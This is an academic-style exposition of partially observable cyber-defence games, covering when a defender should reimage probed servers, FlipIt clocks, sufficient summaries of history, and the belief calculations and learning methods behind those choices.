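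The real mismatch could be much smaller than these upper bounds, so it is worth computing directly. Suppose two defenders face attacker A. After the third probe, one holds the correct belief of 0.14 and the other starts from a guess of 0.5. Every silent step multiplies both defenders' odds by 1.11, so the ratio between their odds never changes. After 10 silent steps their beliefs are 0.32 and 0.74, further apart than at the start. After 30 they are 0.79 and 0.96, closer only because both are approaching certainty. A new probe would end the disagreement at once. Against attacker B, silence never brings the two beliefs closer.

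A window also loses facts that fall outside it. At step 130, a ten-step window on the quiet server contains only silence, as does the window on a server that came back from a reimage long ago and has had no probes since. The first server is compromised with probability 0.44 against attacker A, and the second is certainly clean. The window must cover 30 steps to include the reimage at step 100. With two possible observations and two possible actions per step, a single server then has 2^61 possible windows by Kara and Yüksel's count, or about 2 × 10^18.

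Dobson and colleagues avoid the need for filter stability by assuming decodability, which means that someone who sees one observation can guess the current state correctly with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. A single server meets this condition. The defender knows the probe count and whether the server is online, so they only have to guess the owner, and a coin toss is right half the time. Over ten steps, at least one toss is right with probability 99.9%. The defender does not know which one, so the algorithm keeps and updates a probability for each possible time of the latest correct guess. The belief may still depend on the whole history, but this short list approximates it well enough for planning.

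With ten servers, a guess is right about all ten owners once in 1,024 tries, so the list would have to reach back about 7,000 steps for the same assurance. Even for one server, the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. If every unknown constant in the running-time bound is set to 1 and the allowed error is one point over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10^83 operations.

### What a summary saves, and what it doesn't

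None of these theorems justifies a short window for the server game, but a summary can keep old facts that a window drops. If the defender tracks each server's probe count, capped at 10, and the times since its last probe and last reimage, each capped at 50, then one server has at most 11 × 51 × 51 = 28,611 summaries. About half of those cannot occur, because the last counted probe must have come after the last reimage.

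| What the defender acts on | One server | Ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history after 10 steps | 1 million | 7 × 10^20 |
| Full history after 1,000 steps | 10^602 | 10^2083 |
| Window of 10 steps | 2 million | 7 × 10^21 |
| Window of 50 steps | 3 × 10^30 | 10^105 |
| Three numbers per server, with caps | 29,000 | 4 × 10^44 |

The number of summaries stays the same however long the game lasts. Histories outnumber them from the eighth step for one server and from the twenty-second for ten. But each additional server multiplies the number of joint summaries by 29,000, so ten servers have about 4 × 10^44, which is also too many to store in a table. Eghtesad and colleagues describe the same problem in moving-target defence generally, where the number of combinations can be huge even with a handful of machines.

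One remedy is to score each server separately. The defender fills in a single table of 29,000 entries, looks up each of the ten servers in it and reimages the one with the most urgent entry. This takes little computation, but it ignores what happens on the other servers. As the previous section showed, a step with no probe on any server is stronger evidence of a takeover than a step with no probe on one server. The loss from a reimage also depends on how many servers the defender holds. Taking a healthy server offline lowers the defender's payoff by 0.011 per step if the defender holds all ten, and by 0.087 if it holds only five.

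The other remedy is a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters that takes all thirty numbers as input and estimates how good each of the eleven actions is. It doesn't need a separate entry for each combination because it gives similar estimates for similar summaries. A server that has been quiet for 14 steps, for example, should get nearly the same treatment as one that has been quiet for 15. Eghtesad and colleagues use a neural network for this. The estimates may be wrong, however, especially for combinations that rarely came up in training.

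## Choosing which counts and clocks to keep

The capped summary of three numbers per server, a probe count and two clocks, comes from Eghtesad and colleagues. They added the two clocks to the latest observation so that the defender could judge a quiet server without storing a long history.

In the earlier version of their work, the defender describes each server by five numbers:

- whether the server is online (1) or offline (0)
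- the number of steps until it comes back online
- the number of probes the defender has seen since the last reimage
- the number of steps since the last probe the defender saw
- the number of steps since the last reimage

Ten servers make fifty numbers. The published version folds the first two into a single entry.

### What each number adds

Knowing which servers are online keeps the defender from wasting its one action per step on reimaging an offline server, which has no effect. Knowing how many steps remain until a server is back helps the defender time its reimages. With three servers offline, taking down a healthy fourth server lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.043 per step. If those three return in the next step, waiting for them reduces the loss to 0.011.

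The probe count determines the chance that the attacker's next attempt succeeds. The count does not include how long it has been since the last probe, so the defender tracks that time separately.

The time since the last reimage matters most when the defender misses probes. Suppose the miss rate is 0.5 and the defender faces attacker B, which probes the server with probability 0.1 in each step whether or not it controls the server. Suppose also that the defender has seen no probe since the reimage, so the probe count is 0. The chance that the server is compromised is 0 when it comes back online, 0.12 after 30 steps and 0.53 after 100. Of the five numbers, only the reimage clock differs between these moments.

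In FlipIt, two players secretly take one resource from each other, and the clock a player needs depends on how its opponent moves. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, trained a player that learns the time of its opponent's latest move whenever it moves itself. Against an opponent that moves every 50 steps, the player needs the time since the opponent's last move. With a move cost of 25, its best strategy is to move one step after the opponent, which gives it control for 49 steps out of 50 and a benefit of (49 − 25) / 50 = 0.48 per step. Against a memoryless opponent, that clock is useless, and the player needs the time since its own last move. If such an opponent moves every 100 steps on average, the best interval between the player's own moves is 53 steps at a move cost of 10 and 389 steps at a cost of 90.

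A player that doesn't know which opponent it faces can keep both clocks. With both, Oakley and Oprea's player came close to the best strategy against each opponent, but it took much longer to learn. If each clock has 50 possible readings, the player has to learn what to do for 2,500 pairs of readings instead of 50 single readings.

In the server game, the time since the last probe is a clock on the opponent's actions. It helps the defender against attacker A, which stops probing once it holds a server, but not against attacker B. The time since the last reimage is a clock on the defender's own actions.

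The online status and the steps until return add almost nothing to the reimage clock. A reimage always takes a server offline for 7 steps, so a clock reading of 4 means that the server is offline and will be back in 3. The exception is the start of the game, when every server is online without having been reimaged. If the clock starts at 0, the status distinguishes a server in step 4 of the game from one that went offline four steps ago. The status and the steps until return would also matter more if the downtime varied, an extension that Wellman and Prakash planned.

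### How the numbers change

| Event on the server | Online? | Steps until back | Probes seen | Steps since last seen probe | Steps since reimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | online once the steps until back reach 0 | falls by 1, stops at 0 | same | +1 | +1 |
| Probe, seen | online | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Probe, missed | online | 0 | same | +1 | +1 |
| Reimage | offline | 7 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

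For an online server, the rows for a missed probe and for no event are identical because the defender cannot tell the two apart. The first row also covers a probe on an offline server.

A probe and a reimage can also hit the same server in one step. Wellman and Prakash break such ties at random, but the order makes little difference because the server ends up offline with a probe count of 0 either way.

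### One server, step by step

Suppose the defender reimages a server at step 3, before anyone has probed it, and the server is back online at step 10. The defender detects every probe. It sees probes at steps 12, 15 and 16 and then none up to step 36.

| Step | Online? | Steps until back | Probes seen | Steps since last seen probe | Steps since reimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | offline | 7 | 0 | none yet | 0 |
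| 9 | offline | 1 | 0 | none yet | 6 |
| 10 | online | 0 | 0 | none yet | 7 |
| 12 | online | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 14 | online | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 15 | online | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 16 | online | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| 26 | online | 0 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 36 | online | 0 | 3 | 20 | 33 |

The last row also shows roughly how fast the attacker probes. The server came back from reimaging 26 steps ago and the last probe was 20 steps ago, so all three probes fell within seven steps. An attacker that probes this fast is unlikely to pause for 20 steps by chance. If the reimage clock read 300 instead, the three probes could be spread over as many as 281 steps, and a gap of 20 would not be unusual.

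A second history has the same reimage at step 3 but probes at steps 10, 11 and 16. At step 36 the server is again online with 0 steps to wait, three probes, 20 steps since the last probe and 33 since the reimage. The summary doesn't record when the first two probes occurred. They could have fallen on any two of the six steps from 10 to 15, so fifteen different histories since the reimage end in the same five numbers. Whether the same action is best for all of them depends on how the attacker times its probes.

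The summary also leaves out the current step. If everything in the first history happened 500 steps later, the five numbers at step 536 would be the same as those at step 36. That is harmless for most of the game, but a server taken offline for a reimage at step 995 doesn't come back before the game ends at step 1,000, so reimaging that late cannot benefit the defender.

### Where the clocks start and stop

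The time since the last probe is undefined for a server that nobody has probed. Oakley and Oprea set their opponent clock to −1 until the player knows of at least one move. That works well in a table, where −1 gets its own row. But a neural network tends to give similar answers for similar numbers, so its answers for −1 may be close to those for 0, which means that a probe has just arrived. Starting the clock at its maximum is safer, because an unprobed server is more like one probed long ago than one just probed. The probe count still distinguishes an unprobed server, where it is 0, from one probed long ago, where it is at least 1.

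Eghtesad and colleagues define the clock as the time since the last observed probe, even if that probe came before the latest reimage, so the clock keeps running while the server is offline. Suppose a defender looks only at the clock and reimages any server after 20 silent steps. When the server comes back, the clock reads 27, so the defender reimages it again immediately, and then again seven steps later. The defender avoids this if it also checks that the probe count is at least 1, or if it resets the clock at every reimage.

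The next choice is where to cap the probe count and the two clocks. Eghtesad and colleagues let all three run from 0 to T, the length of the game, and count (2T³)^M possible summaries for M servers, or about 10^93 for ten servers and 1,000 steps. They expect the values to stay far below T in actual play, which supports a cap. Capping the probe count at 10 loses little, because an undisturbed attacker needs more than ten probes for only 6% of servers.

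How much information a cap on the clocks loses depends on how often the attacker probes. If attacker A probes with probability 0.1 per step, a server with three probes is compromised with probability 0.97 after 50 silent steps and 0.99 after 60, so a cap of 50 loses almost nothing. If A probes with probability 0.02 per step, the probability of compromise is 0.31 after 50 silent steps and 0.55 after 100, but the capped clock shows 50 in both cases. To choose a cap, the defender has to guess how slowly the attacker may probe.

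A neural network also needs these numbers on a common scale. The network that Eghtesad and colleagues use passes its inputs through the tanh function, which is almost flat above 3 and below −3. A raw reading of 300 can push the function into the flat part, where 300 and 600 give almost the same output. Dividing each number by its cap keeps it between 0 and 1. Another option is to take logarithms, so that the difference between 2 and 4 silent steps counts as much as the difference between 20 and 40.

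### Last known and last actual moves

A clock can only count from the last event that the player knows about. Oakley and Oprea distinguish this value from the time since the opponent's actual last move, which is never longer. *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt* (Greige and Chin, 2020) gives an example of the difference. The player moves at steps 1 and 6, and its opponent moves at steps 0, 2 and 4. At step 1 the player learns of the move at step 0. By step 5 its clock reads 5, although the opponent last moved one step earlier. When the player moves again at step 6, it learns of the move at step 4 but never of the one at step 2. Greige and Chin's neural network takes only the time since the player's own last move and the time since the opponent's last known move, so the move at step 2 never affects its input.

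In FlipIt, a player's information goes out of date because it learns nothing between its own moves. The defender in the server game has outdated information only when it misses a probe, which can happen at any time without it noticing. If the miss rate is 0.5, attacker B is at work and the probe clock reads 20, B has sent at least one unseen probe in those 20 steps with probability 0.66. The clock is then too high and the probe count too low. A defender that misses probes doesn't have the information to correct the clock, so it has to treat the count as a minimum and the clock as a maximum.

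### The attacker's clock

The attacker needs less added information than the defender. For each server, it tracks how many times it has probed the server since the last reimage it knows of, which player is in control, and whether the server was online when it last looked. Eghtesad and colleagues add one clock, the time since the attacker's last probe, because the only event the attacker can miss is the reimage of a healthy server.

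Suppose the defender reimages a random online server every four steps. About eight servers are online at any time, so each has roughly a 3% chance per step of being reimaged. If the attacker leaves a healthy server alone for 20 steps, it loses its progress there with probability 0.46. After three failed probes and a 20-step wait, the next probe succeeds about 11% of the time instead of 18.1%, because a reimage may have reset the probe count or the server may still be offline.

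Under Wellman and Prakash's rules, the attacker sees the server's full state right after a probe, so it can correct its count and restart the clock. If the defender misses no probes, the attacker can also use this clock to measure how long a stolen server has looked quiet, which helps an attacker that wants to reset the defender's clock on purpose.

### Rules written by hand

Prakash and Wellman tested defenders that used some of these numbers long before anyone trained a policy on them. Their simplest active defender, Uniform, reimages a random online server at regular intervals and uses only each server's online status.

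*MaxProbe* also reimages at regular intervals, every four steps in the baseline game, but picks the online server with the most probes since its last reimage, breaking ties at random. It uses neither clock. If one server has four probes, the latest in this step, and another has three probes followed by 20 steps without one, MaxProbe reimages the server with four. Against attacker A, that server is compromised with probability 0.18 and the other with probability 0.57.

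*Probe-Count-or-Period* reimages a server after too many probes or, if the server has been probed at least once, after too long without another probe. Wellman and Prakash tried probe limits π from 1 to 4 and quiet periods P from 10 to 300 time units. They describe the limit as "more than π" probes, but also say that with π = 1 the defender reacts to the first probe, so the rule must act on the probe that reaches π. In the trace, it would reimage the server at step 16 with π = 3, or at step 26 with π = 4 and P = 10.

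Eghtesad and colleagues raise π to 7 and omit the condition that the server must have been probed. As written, their rule would reimage servers that nobody has attacked. MaxProbe would too, because it would pick a server at random when every count is 0. But when the attacker does nothing, both defenders earn 98.20, the payoff for a game in which nobody acts, so the simulated versions must skip unprobed servers.

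In the 2014 game with three servers, π = 1 was a strong deterrent. The attacker immediately lost every server it took, so it did best to stay away. The same was true in the simulations for π = 2 or 3 with P = 10. That game rewards the attacker only for servers it controls. In the main setting of the ten-server game, the attacker gains as much from an offline server as from a stolen one. A defender with π = 1 therefore helps the attacker by taking probed servers offline, and a probe that costs 0.20 brings in about 0.76. An attacker that probes a new server at every step keeps seven offline, which leaves the defender with about 0.62 per step instead of 0.98.

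Probe-Count-or-Period uses the probe count and the probe clock separately. Against attacker A, after 20 silent steps, a server is compromised with probability 0.30 if it has had one probe and 0.74 if it has had six, but a rule with a limit of 7 and a period of 20 treats the two servers alike. Probe-Count-or-Period also ignores how many other servers are offline, which determines how much the defender loses by reimaging.

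*Control-Threshold* calculates the expected number of servers under the defender's control by adding up the chance that each of the ten servers' last probe succeeded and subtracting the total from ten. If the result is below eight and at least four steps have passed since the last reimage of any server, it reimages the server whose last probe had the highest chance of success.

The expected number of servers under the defender's control falls far too slowly against an attacker that works on one server until it takes it and then moves on. Taking a server requires 5.6 probes on average, after which the rule puts the chance of compromise at only about 0.24, and this estimate doesn't rise once the probes stop. Eight stolen servers therefore bring the expected number down to only about 8.1, so the defender usually does nothing until the attacker is working on the ninth. In simulations by Eghtesad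 and colleagues, Control-Threshold earned 49.62 against this attacker, while a defender that never reimages earned 47.69.

All of these rules ignore the time since each server's last reimage, which matters most when the defender cannot see probes. All except Uniform also depend on accurate counts. When Eghtesad and colleagues set the miss rate to 0.5, Probe-Count-or-Period did much worse than before, and the defender played Uniform in the equilibrium among the hand-written strategies.

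## Testing whether the summary loses anything that matters

Fifteen histories lead to the same five numbers for the server the defender reimaged at step 3: online, no steps to wait, three probes, 20 steps since the last probe and 33 since the reimage. If the best action is the same after all fifteen, the defender loses nothing by forgetting which one occurred. For a given attacker, the defender can calculate whether it is the same.

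### The test

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition. A summary is an information state, or a sufficient summary, if for every history and every action

expected payoff given the history = expected payoff given the summary

probabilities of the next summary given the history = probabilities of the next summary given the summary.

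They prove that a player who plans with such a summary does exactly as well as one who plans with the full history. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In the last step only the expected payoff matters, and the summary gives it correctly. In the step before, the player also needs the probability of reaching each possible next summary, which the current summary gives correctly, and the value of that next summary, which is known from the last step. The same argument covers every earlier step.

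The second condition is often easier to check in two parts. The player must be able to update the summary from its old value, the latest action and the new observation, and the summary must predict the next observation as well as the full history does. The five numbers pass the first part, because the defender can update them without the earlier history. Two histories with the same five numbers should give the same chance of a probe in the next step, which tests the second part, and the same chance that the attacker holds the server, which tests the payoff condition. If either chance differs, the summary loses information.

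One of their examples is close to the server game. A machine wears out in random stages that its operator can see only by stopping it for an inspection, after which the operator can repair or replace it. The condition in which the operator last left the machine and the time since then are a sufficient summary. A defender who sees no probes is in the same position. A reimage leaves the server clean, so if the attacker's behaviour depends only on the server's condition, the defender needs to know only the time since the reimage.

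Subramanian and colleagues also point out that the operator can find a good policy based on these two numbers by trial and error, without knowing how fast the machine wears out or what a repair costs.

### A case where three numbers are enough

Attacker A from the belief calculation probes a server with probability p in each step until it takes control, and then stops. Suppose first that the defender sees every probe. The j-th probe fails with probability e^(−αj), so K probes in a row all fail with probability

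e^(−α) × e^(−2α) × … × e^(−Kα) = e^(−αK(K+1)/2).

The times of the probes do not appear in this formula because they affect only the chance that A probes at those particular steps, which cancels as before. This leaves the chance that the K-th probe succeeded, 1 − e^(−αK), and the number of silent steps since. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the belief that the server is compromised is 0.57 after any of the fifteen histories. The time since the reimage matters only while the server is offline.

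Now suppose that the defender misses each probe independently with probability ν. Let k be the number of probes it has seen, n the time since the last of them and r the time since the reimage. Between the server's return and the last seen probe there were

u = r − n − k − 6

steps in which the defender saw nothing, and any of them may hide a probe. If h of them do, the last seen probe was really number K = k + h. Because A stops after a success, all the probes before it must have failed. The weight of each possible h is therefore proportional to

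C(u, h) × (pν)^h × (1 − p)^(u−h) × e^(−αK(K−1)/2),

where C(u, h) is the number of ways to place h hidden probes in u steps. Every placement has the same probability, because the chance that the probes all fail depends only on how many there were. So k, n and r fix the probabilities for the true probe count at the last seen probe. What can have happened since then depends only on that count and on n. The three numbers determine the probability of every hidden condition the server can be in, which makes them a sufficient summary for that server.

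With a miss rate of 0.5, the belief after all fifteen histories is 0.50. If the reimage clock read 133 instead of 33, with the same three seen probes and the same 20 steps of silence, the belief would be 0.70. A probably made several probes that the defender missed during the 100 extra steps, so the last seen probe is more likely to have succeeded. A defender who sees every probe would put the belief at 0.57 in both cases.

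The result extends to ten servers if the attacker probes each one independently, which the original game allows because a player may act on several servers at once. The thirty numbers then give ten separate beliefs, which determine the expected payoff.

### When the probe count is unnecessary

The probe count may be unnecessary if earlier probes do not raise the next one's chance of success, as in Datar and Dujardin's memoryless version of the game. The expression 1 − e^(−α(ρ+1)) appears in both their version and the ten-server game because it can mean two things. If every probe has the same chance of success, 1 − e^(−α), it is the chance that at least one of ρ + 1 probes succeeds. Eghtesad and colleagues use it as the chance that the next probe succeeds after ρ have failed.

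If every probe has the same chance of success, a defender facing attacker A can ignore the number of past probes. A new probe proves that the defender still controlled the server until that moment, and it succeeds with probability 4.9% however many came before it. This holds for missed probes as well. The defender then needs to track only the time since the last seen probe or return from a reimage, whichever was later, and which of the two it was. After 20 silent steps, the defender's belief that the server is compromised is 0.30, whether the defender has seen one probe or ten. Under the rising chance, it is 0.30 after one probe and 0.84 after ten.

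Against attacker B, which keeps probing servers it holds, the defender needs to know the number of probes, K, even if every probe has the same chance of success. Any of the K probes may have succeeded, so the defender's belief that the attacker holds the server is 1 − e^(−αK), or 0.14 after three probes and 0.39 after ten. Datar and Dujardin's belief update for a seen probe has this form, because it multiplies the defender's chance of being in control by e^(−α) each time. But the best attacker in their model stops probing after a takeover, and against such an attacker the belief right after the tenth probe should be 0.05 instead of 0.39.

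### What breaks it

The derivation relies on A's habits, and small changes to them can make two histories with the same summary lead to different beliefs.

One such change is a probing rate that depends on progress. Suppose the attacker probes a fresh server with probability 0.02 per step but one it has already started on with probability 0.2, and the defender misses half the probes. In two histories, the server has been online for 30 steps and the defender has seen two probes, the second just now. In the first history, the earlier probe came in the server's first step online, and in the second history it came one step before the later probe. The attacker was already working on the server during the long gap in the first history, so the defender probably missed several probes. The belief is 0.20 after the first history and 0.13 after the second. A defender who sees every probe knows the true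 count, so its belief is 0.10 after both histories and the summary loses nothing.

The summary loses information even when the defender sees every probe if the attacker keeps probing servers it holds, but less often. Suppose it probes at a rate of 0.1 per step before a takeover and 0.02 afterwards, perhaps to keep a stolen server from looking quiet. After the same two histories, the defender's beliefs are 0.19 and 0.10. The long gap is now evidence that the first probe succeeded and the attacker slowed down.

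The loss is much larger when the attacker divides its probes among several servers. For example, with two servers, the attacker might make a probe with probability 0.2 in each step, choosing at random between the servers it does not hold. The defender sees every probe. The first server has had three probes, the last 20 steps ago, and the second has had five, the last just now. If the attacker took the first server 20 steps ago, all its later probes had to go to the second server, at twice the usual rate. Each probe on the second server since then therefore doubles the odds that the attacker holds the first. The defender's belief that the first server is compromised is 0.84 if all five probes on the second came in the last 20 steps, and 0.24 if only one did.

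Both histories have the same probe counts, probe clocks and reimage clocks for both servers, so even a defender who looks at all the numbers together cannot tell the histories apart. With two servers, the defender could repair the summary by also recording, for each server, the number of probes on the other since this one was last probed. With ten servers, the defender would also need to know how those probes were spread over time, since the attacker may have taken other servers in between.

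The summary also loses information about how fast the attacker works. Suppose the defender knows it faces an attacker of type A but not whether it probes with probability 0.1 or 0.02 per step, and considers both equally likely at first. A server is online for 60 steps, with the last probe arriving just before it is reimaged. After the reimage, it receives three probes within nine steps and then none for 30. If the defender saw six probes before the reimage, the attacker is almost certainly the fast one, and the belief that the server is now compromised is 0.79. If it saw only one, the slow attacker remains a serious possibility, and the belief is 0.46. A reimage wipes the attacker's progress from the server but doesn't change who the attacker is. The five numbers keep nothing from before the reimage except, for a while, the probe clock.

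This problem arises only when the attacker's speed varies from game to game, because a defender that always trains and plays against the same attacker can learn that attacker's speed during training. A running total of probes and online time over the whole game would preserve much of the information missing from the summary.

### How much a lossy summary can cost

Few summaries pass the test exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues also define an approximate information state. The expected payoff may be wrong by up to ε, and the probabilities of the next summary by up to δ, where δ is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next summaries. For a game without an end and a discount factor γ, planning with such a summary loses at most

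2ε / (1 − γ) + γ × δ × S / (1 − γ)²

compared with the full history, where S is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs per step.

At γ = 0.99 the second term is 9,900 × δ × S, so even small errors give a large bound. Consider a one-server version of the game against attacker A, with payoffs of 0.982 when the defender holds the server and 0.269 when it doesn't, and a probe clock that stops at 50. For a server with one probe, the chance of another in the next step is 0.9% after 50 silent steps and then falls towards zero. The capped summary must use one value for every silence of 50 steps or more. The best value, about 0.46%, can still be off by 0.46 percentage points, which makes δ about 0.009. The second term is then 64 points, out of a possible 98.

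The true loss is probably close to zero. The belief that such a server is compromised passes one half after 29 silent steps, so the clock never reaches 50 if the defender reimages around then. The bound is loose because ε and δ are the largest errors over all histories, including those that a sensible policy avoids. The theorem is more useful as a guide for training. Subramanian and colleagues build a learning method that adjusts a summary to reduce both errors.

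A small prediction error matters only if it changes the best action. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, use this fact to derive a lower bound on the loss of any player with limited memory. They sort beliefs into groups such that each group requires a different action and any other action loses at least η. A player whose memory does not distinguish the groups must sometimes choose wrongly. The bound is the product of the discount, η, the probability of reaching one of these beliefs, and a measure of how much doubt about the group remains given the player's memory and current observation.

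In one example, the player tracks an object that moves around a circle of K positions. A sensor sometimes reports the object's position and otherwise reports only its latest movement. If the readings are reliable and the memory has M possible values, where M divides K, the player must lose a fraction 1 − M/K of the reward from the steps where the sensor reports only a movement. With 16 positions and 8 memory values, the player loses half of that reward.

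Their general formula gives a bound of zero when the defender is choosing between reimaging a single server and waiting, because it subtracts one bit from the remaining uncertainty, and uncertainty between two groups is never more than one bit. A direct count still gives a useful bound. If two equally likely histories share a summary and require different actions, the defender chooses wrongly at least half the time and loses at least η/2 on average at that moment. This applies in the two-server example if the defender wants to reimage when the belief is 0.84 and wait when it is 0.24.

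### Sufficient against whom?

All of these tests assume a fixed attacker. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, extend the definition of an information state to games and note that a summary may be an information state against one opponent strategy but not against another. For example, the three numbers are sufficient against attacker A but not against the attacker that slows down after a takeover.

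Tang and colleagues define two stronger properties that do not depend on a particular strategy. Summaries are *mutually sufficient* if each player loses nothing by using only its own summary when the others use only theirs, whatever strategies the others base on them. At least one equilibrium then exists in which every player uses only its summary. A summary is *unilaterally sufficient* if its player loses nothing by using it alone, even against opponents who use their full histories. If every player has such a summary, the players can use only their summaries and still reach every equilibrium payoff they could reach with full histories.

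The three numbers are not part of a mutually sufficient pair if the attacker's summary includes who holds the server. The attacker could then probe more slowly after a takeover, in which case the defender needs to know the gaps between earlier probes.

They illustrate the difference between the two properties with a game of two moves. Alice picks 0 or 1, and she gains that amount while Bob loses it. Bob sees her choice and then decides whether she gains or loses 1, which doesn't affect his own payoff. Nothing he remembers can improve his payoff, so an empty summary is enough for him in the mutual sense. In one equilibrium he always gives Alice 1, she picks 1, and he ends with −1. But if he remembers her choice, he can promise to reward a 0 and punish a 1. Alice then picks 0, which earns her 1 in total, whereas picking 1 would earn her 0. Bob ends with 0. With an empty summary he can't make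 that threat, so this equilibrium is lost.

So a player may need to remember something that gives it no information about the hidden state. In the three-server game, the defender that reimaged a server after its first probe kept the attacker away altogether. A single probe makes a takeover only 4.9% likely, which is hardly enough evidence to justify a reimage. Reimaging works as a threat, and the defender has to remember the probe to carry it out.

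### What FlipIt shows about clocks

FlipIt has no probes, so a player can only remember when moves happened. Van Dijk and colleagues compare a player who, each time it moves, learns when its opponent last moved with a player who learns all the opponent's moves. The two do equally well against an opponent with a renewal strategy. Such an opponent in effect starts afresh after each move, so knowing its earlier moves doesn't help.

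This assumes that the player knows the distribution of the opponent's waiting times. A player who doesn't know it can learn it from the gaps between past moves, and van Dijk and colleagues note that an adaptive player can estimate both the opponent's rate and its strategy this way. The full history is useful in that case, just as the probes from before a reimage help a defender judge how fast its attacker works.

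The value of the time since the last move depends on the distribution. If f is the density of the waiting times, F the probability of a wait up to a given length and τ the time since the opponent's last move, then the density for the next move coming x later is

f(τ + x) / (1 − F(τ)).

For an opponent that moves every 50 steps, all of the probability lies at x = 50 − τ, so the clock gives the next move exactly. For an exponential opponent with rate λ, f(τ + x) is λe^(−λ(τ+x)) and 1 − F(τ) is e^(−λτ), so τ cancels and leaves λe^(−λx). The clock is worthless, and van Dijk and colleagues prove that the best reply is to ignore it and move at regular intervals, or not to play at all. If a move costs c and λc is below 1, the best interval d solves

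e^(−λd) × (1 + λd) = 1 − λc.

With λ = 0.01 and c = 10, d is 53 steps, as in the example from QFlip in the previous section.

An opponent can also wait a fixed time Δ after each move, then an exponentially distributed time. If a player finds that the opponent last moved τ ago, it should wait Δ − τ plus a constant when τ is below Δ, and only the constant when τ is above Δ. The player can therefore cap its record of τ at Δ without affecting this decision.

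Attacker A and an exponential opponent in FlipIt both probe at a constant rate, but only A stops when it succeeds, so against A the defender needs to track the time since the last probe.

### Testing the clocks by experiment

Oakley and Oprea tested the choice of clocks by training a player with the opponent's clock, with its own clock, and with both. The player uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each observed situation and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive.

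| Opponent | Clocks used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, every 50 steps, move cost 25 | opponent's | about 0.47 to 0.48 per step after 500,000 steps, against a best possible 0.48 |
| Exponential, one move per 100 steps on average | own | near the best possible within 16,000 steps at low move costs, and after up to 4 million at high ones |
| Periodic and exponential, move cost 10 | both | close to the best possible, but much more slowly |
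| Uniform and normal waiting times, move cost 10 | both | within 0.01 of the opponent's clock alone after 10 million steps |

They also prove that, against the periodic opponent, a player that considers only immediate rewards eventually learns the best strategy. The theorem is stated with the player's own clock, but the proof uses the opponent's. The opponent's clock must be the intended one, because a player cannot tell from its own clock when a periodic opponent will move next unless it already moves in step with that opponent.

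The periodic results also show that a sufficient summary does not guarantee a good policy. In one set-up, where the player gave weight to future rewards and never tried random actions, 19 of 50 runs ended more than 0.02 below the best possible benefit, although the clock contained all the information the player needed. With enough random actions early on, no run fell that far short. A poor training result can therefore come from the learning method, so it does not by itself show that the summary is too small.

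The opponent's clock alone fails the strict test against a uniform opponent. Suppose the opponent waits 30 to 70 steps between moves and its last known move was 60 steps ago, so its clock reads 60. If the player moved one step ago and found no newer move, the probability that the player has since lost control is only 9%. If the player last moved 45 steps ago, that probability is 75%.

In the experiments, the opponent's clock alone nevertheless did at least as well as both clocks together. This is probably because a player with a settled policy always moves at the same readings of the opponent's clock, so it rarely meets both situations and can tell from the reading roughly when it last moved. The second clock would help more early in training, when the player's moves are still partly random, but it also slows learning.

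Greige and Chin note that against an exponential opponent, the opponent's moves no longer affect the player's strategy, so it depends only on the time since the player's own last move and the time left in the game. The server summary leaves out the current step, so it has no equivalent of the time left.

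## Learning when to reimage from the summary

The defender still needs a rule that turns the summary into a decision. For one server and a known attacker, the defender can work out the rule by hand.

### A rule worked by hand

Suppose that control of a server is worth 1 per step, that a reimage takes it offline for 7 steps, and that the defender looks 20 steps ahead. If the server is compromised with probability b, leaving it alone brings an expected 20 × (1 − b). Reimaging brings 13, whoever holds the server now. Reimaging is better when

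13 > 20 × (1 − b), which means b > 7/20 = 0.35.

Attacker A probes with probability 0.1 per step and stops once it holds the server. After three probes, the defender's belief that the server is compromised first exceeds 0.35 at the twelfth silent step. The defender should wait 23 silent steps before reimaging after one probe, but only 7 after five.

This rule assumes that a server the defender controls stays under the defender's control for all 20 steps, although A is still probing it. It compares reimaging now only with never reimaging, not with waiting one more step. It also values each server separately, whereas the real payoff follows an S-shaped curve over all ten. The horizon of 20 steps is a guess. With a horizon of 100, the cut-off would fall to 0.07, and the defender would reimage four silent steps after the first probe, or at the second probe if that came sooner.

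For one server and attacker A, one can drop most of these simplifications and look for the rule that keeps the server in the defender's control for the largest share of time in the long run. Call that share g. A step spent waiting uses up time in which a defender following the best rule would earn g on average, so the defender should keep waiting only while

(1 − b) × (1 + 0.1 × W) > g.

W is the server's value right after another probe, relative to reimaging it then. We get g = 0.737 by working backwards from high probe counts, where W is zero.

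| Probes since the reimage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent steps to wait, hand rule | 23 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent steps to wait, best rule | 23 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rule's cut-off for reimaging depends on the number of probes. It reimages when the believed probability of compromise reaches about 0.34 after one probe and 0.26 after six, because a healthy server that has been probed many times is likely to be compromised soon anyway and is less worth keeping online. The hand rule doesn't account for this, but it still keeps control of the server 73.5% of the time, against 73.7% for the best rule. Datar and Dujardin prove that a single cut-off on the belief is optimal against a fixed attacker in the memoryless version of the game, where every probe has the same chance of success.

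### An exact method for clocks

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends FlipIt, a game in which players secretly take a resource from each other, to several resources. It studies strategies that depend only on the time since the player's own last move on each resource. It computes the best such strategy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and can be solved exactly with standard software.

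In their main example there are two resources, and the attacker benefits only while it holds both. Its clocks read i and j. For each pair of readings the program has four variables, which are the long-run probabilities that the clocks read i and j and that the attacker then takes neither resource, only resource 1, only resource 2, or both. Let q(i, j) be the sum of the four. The attacker maximises

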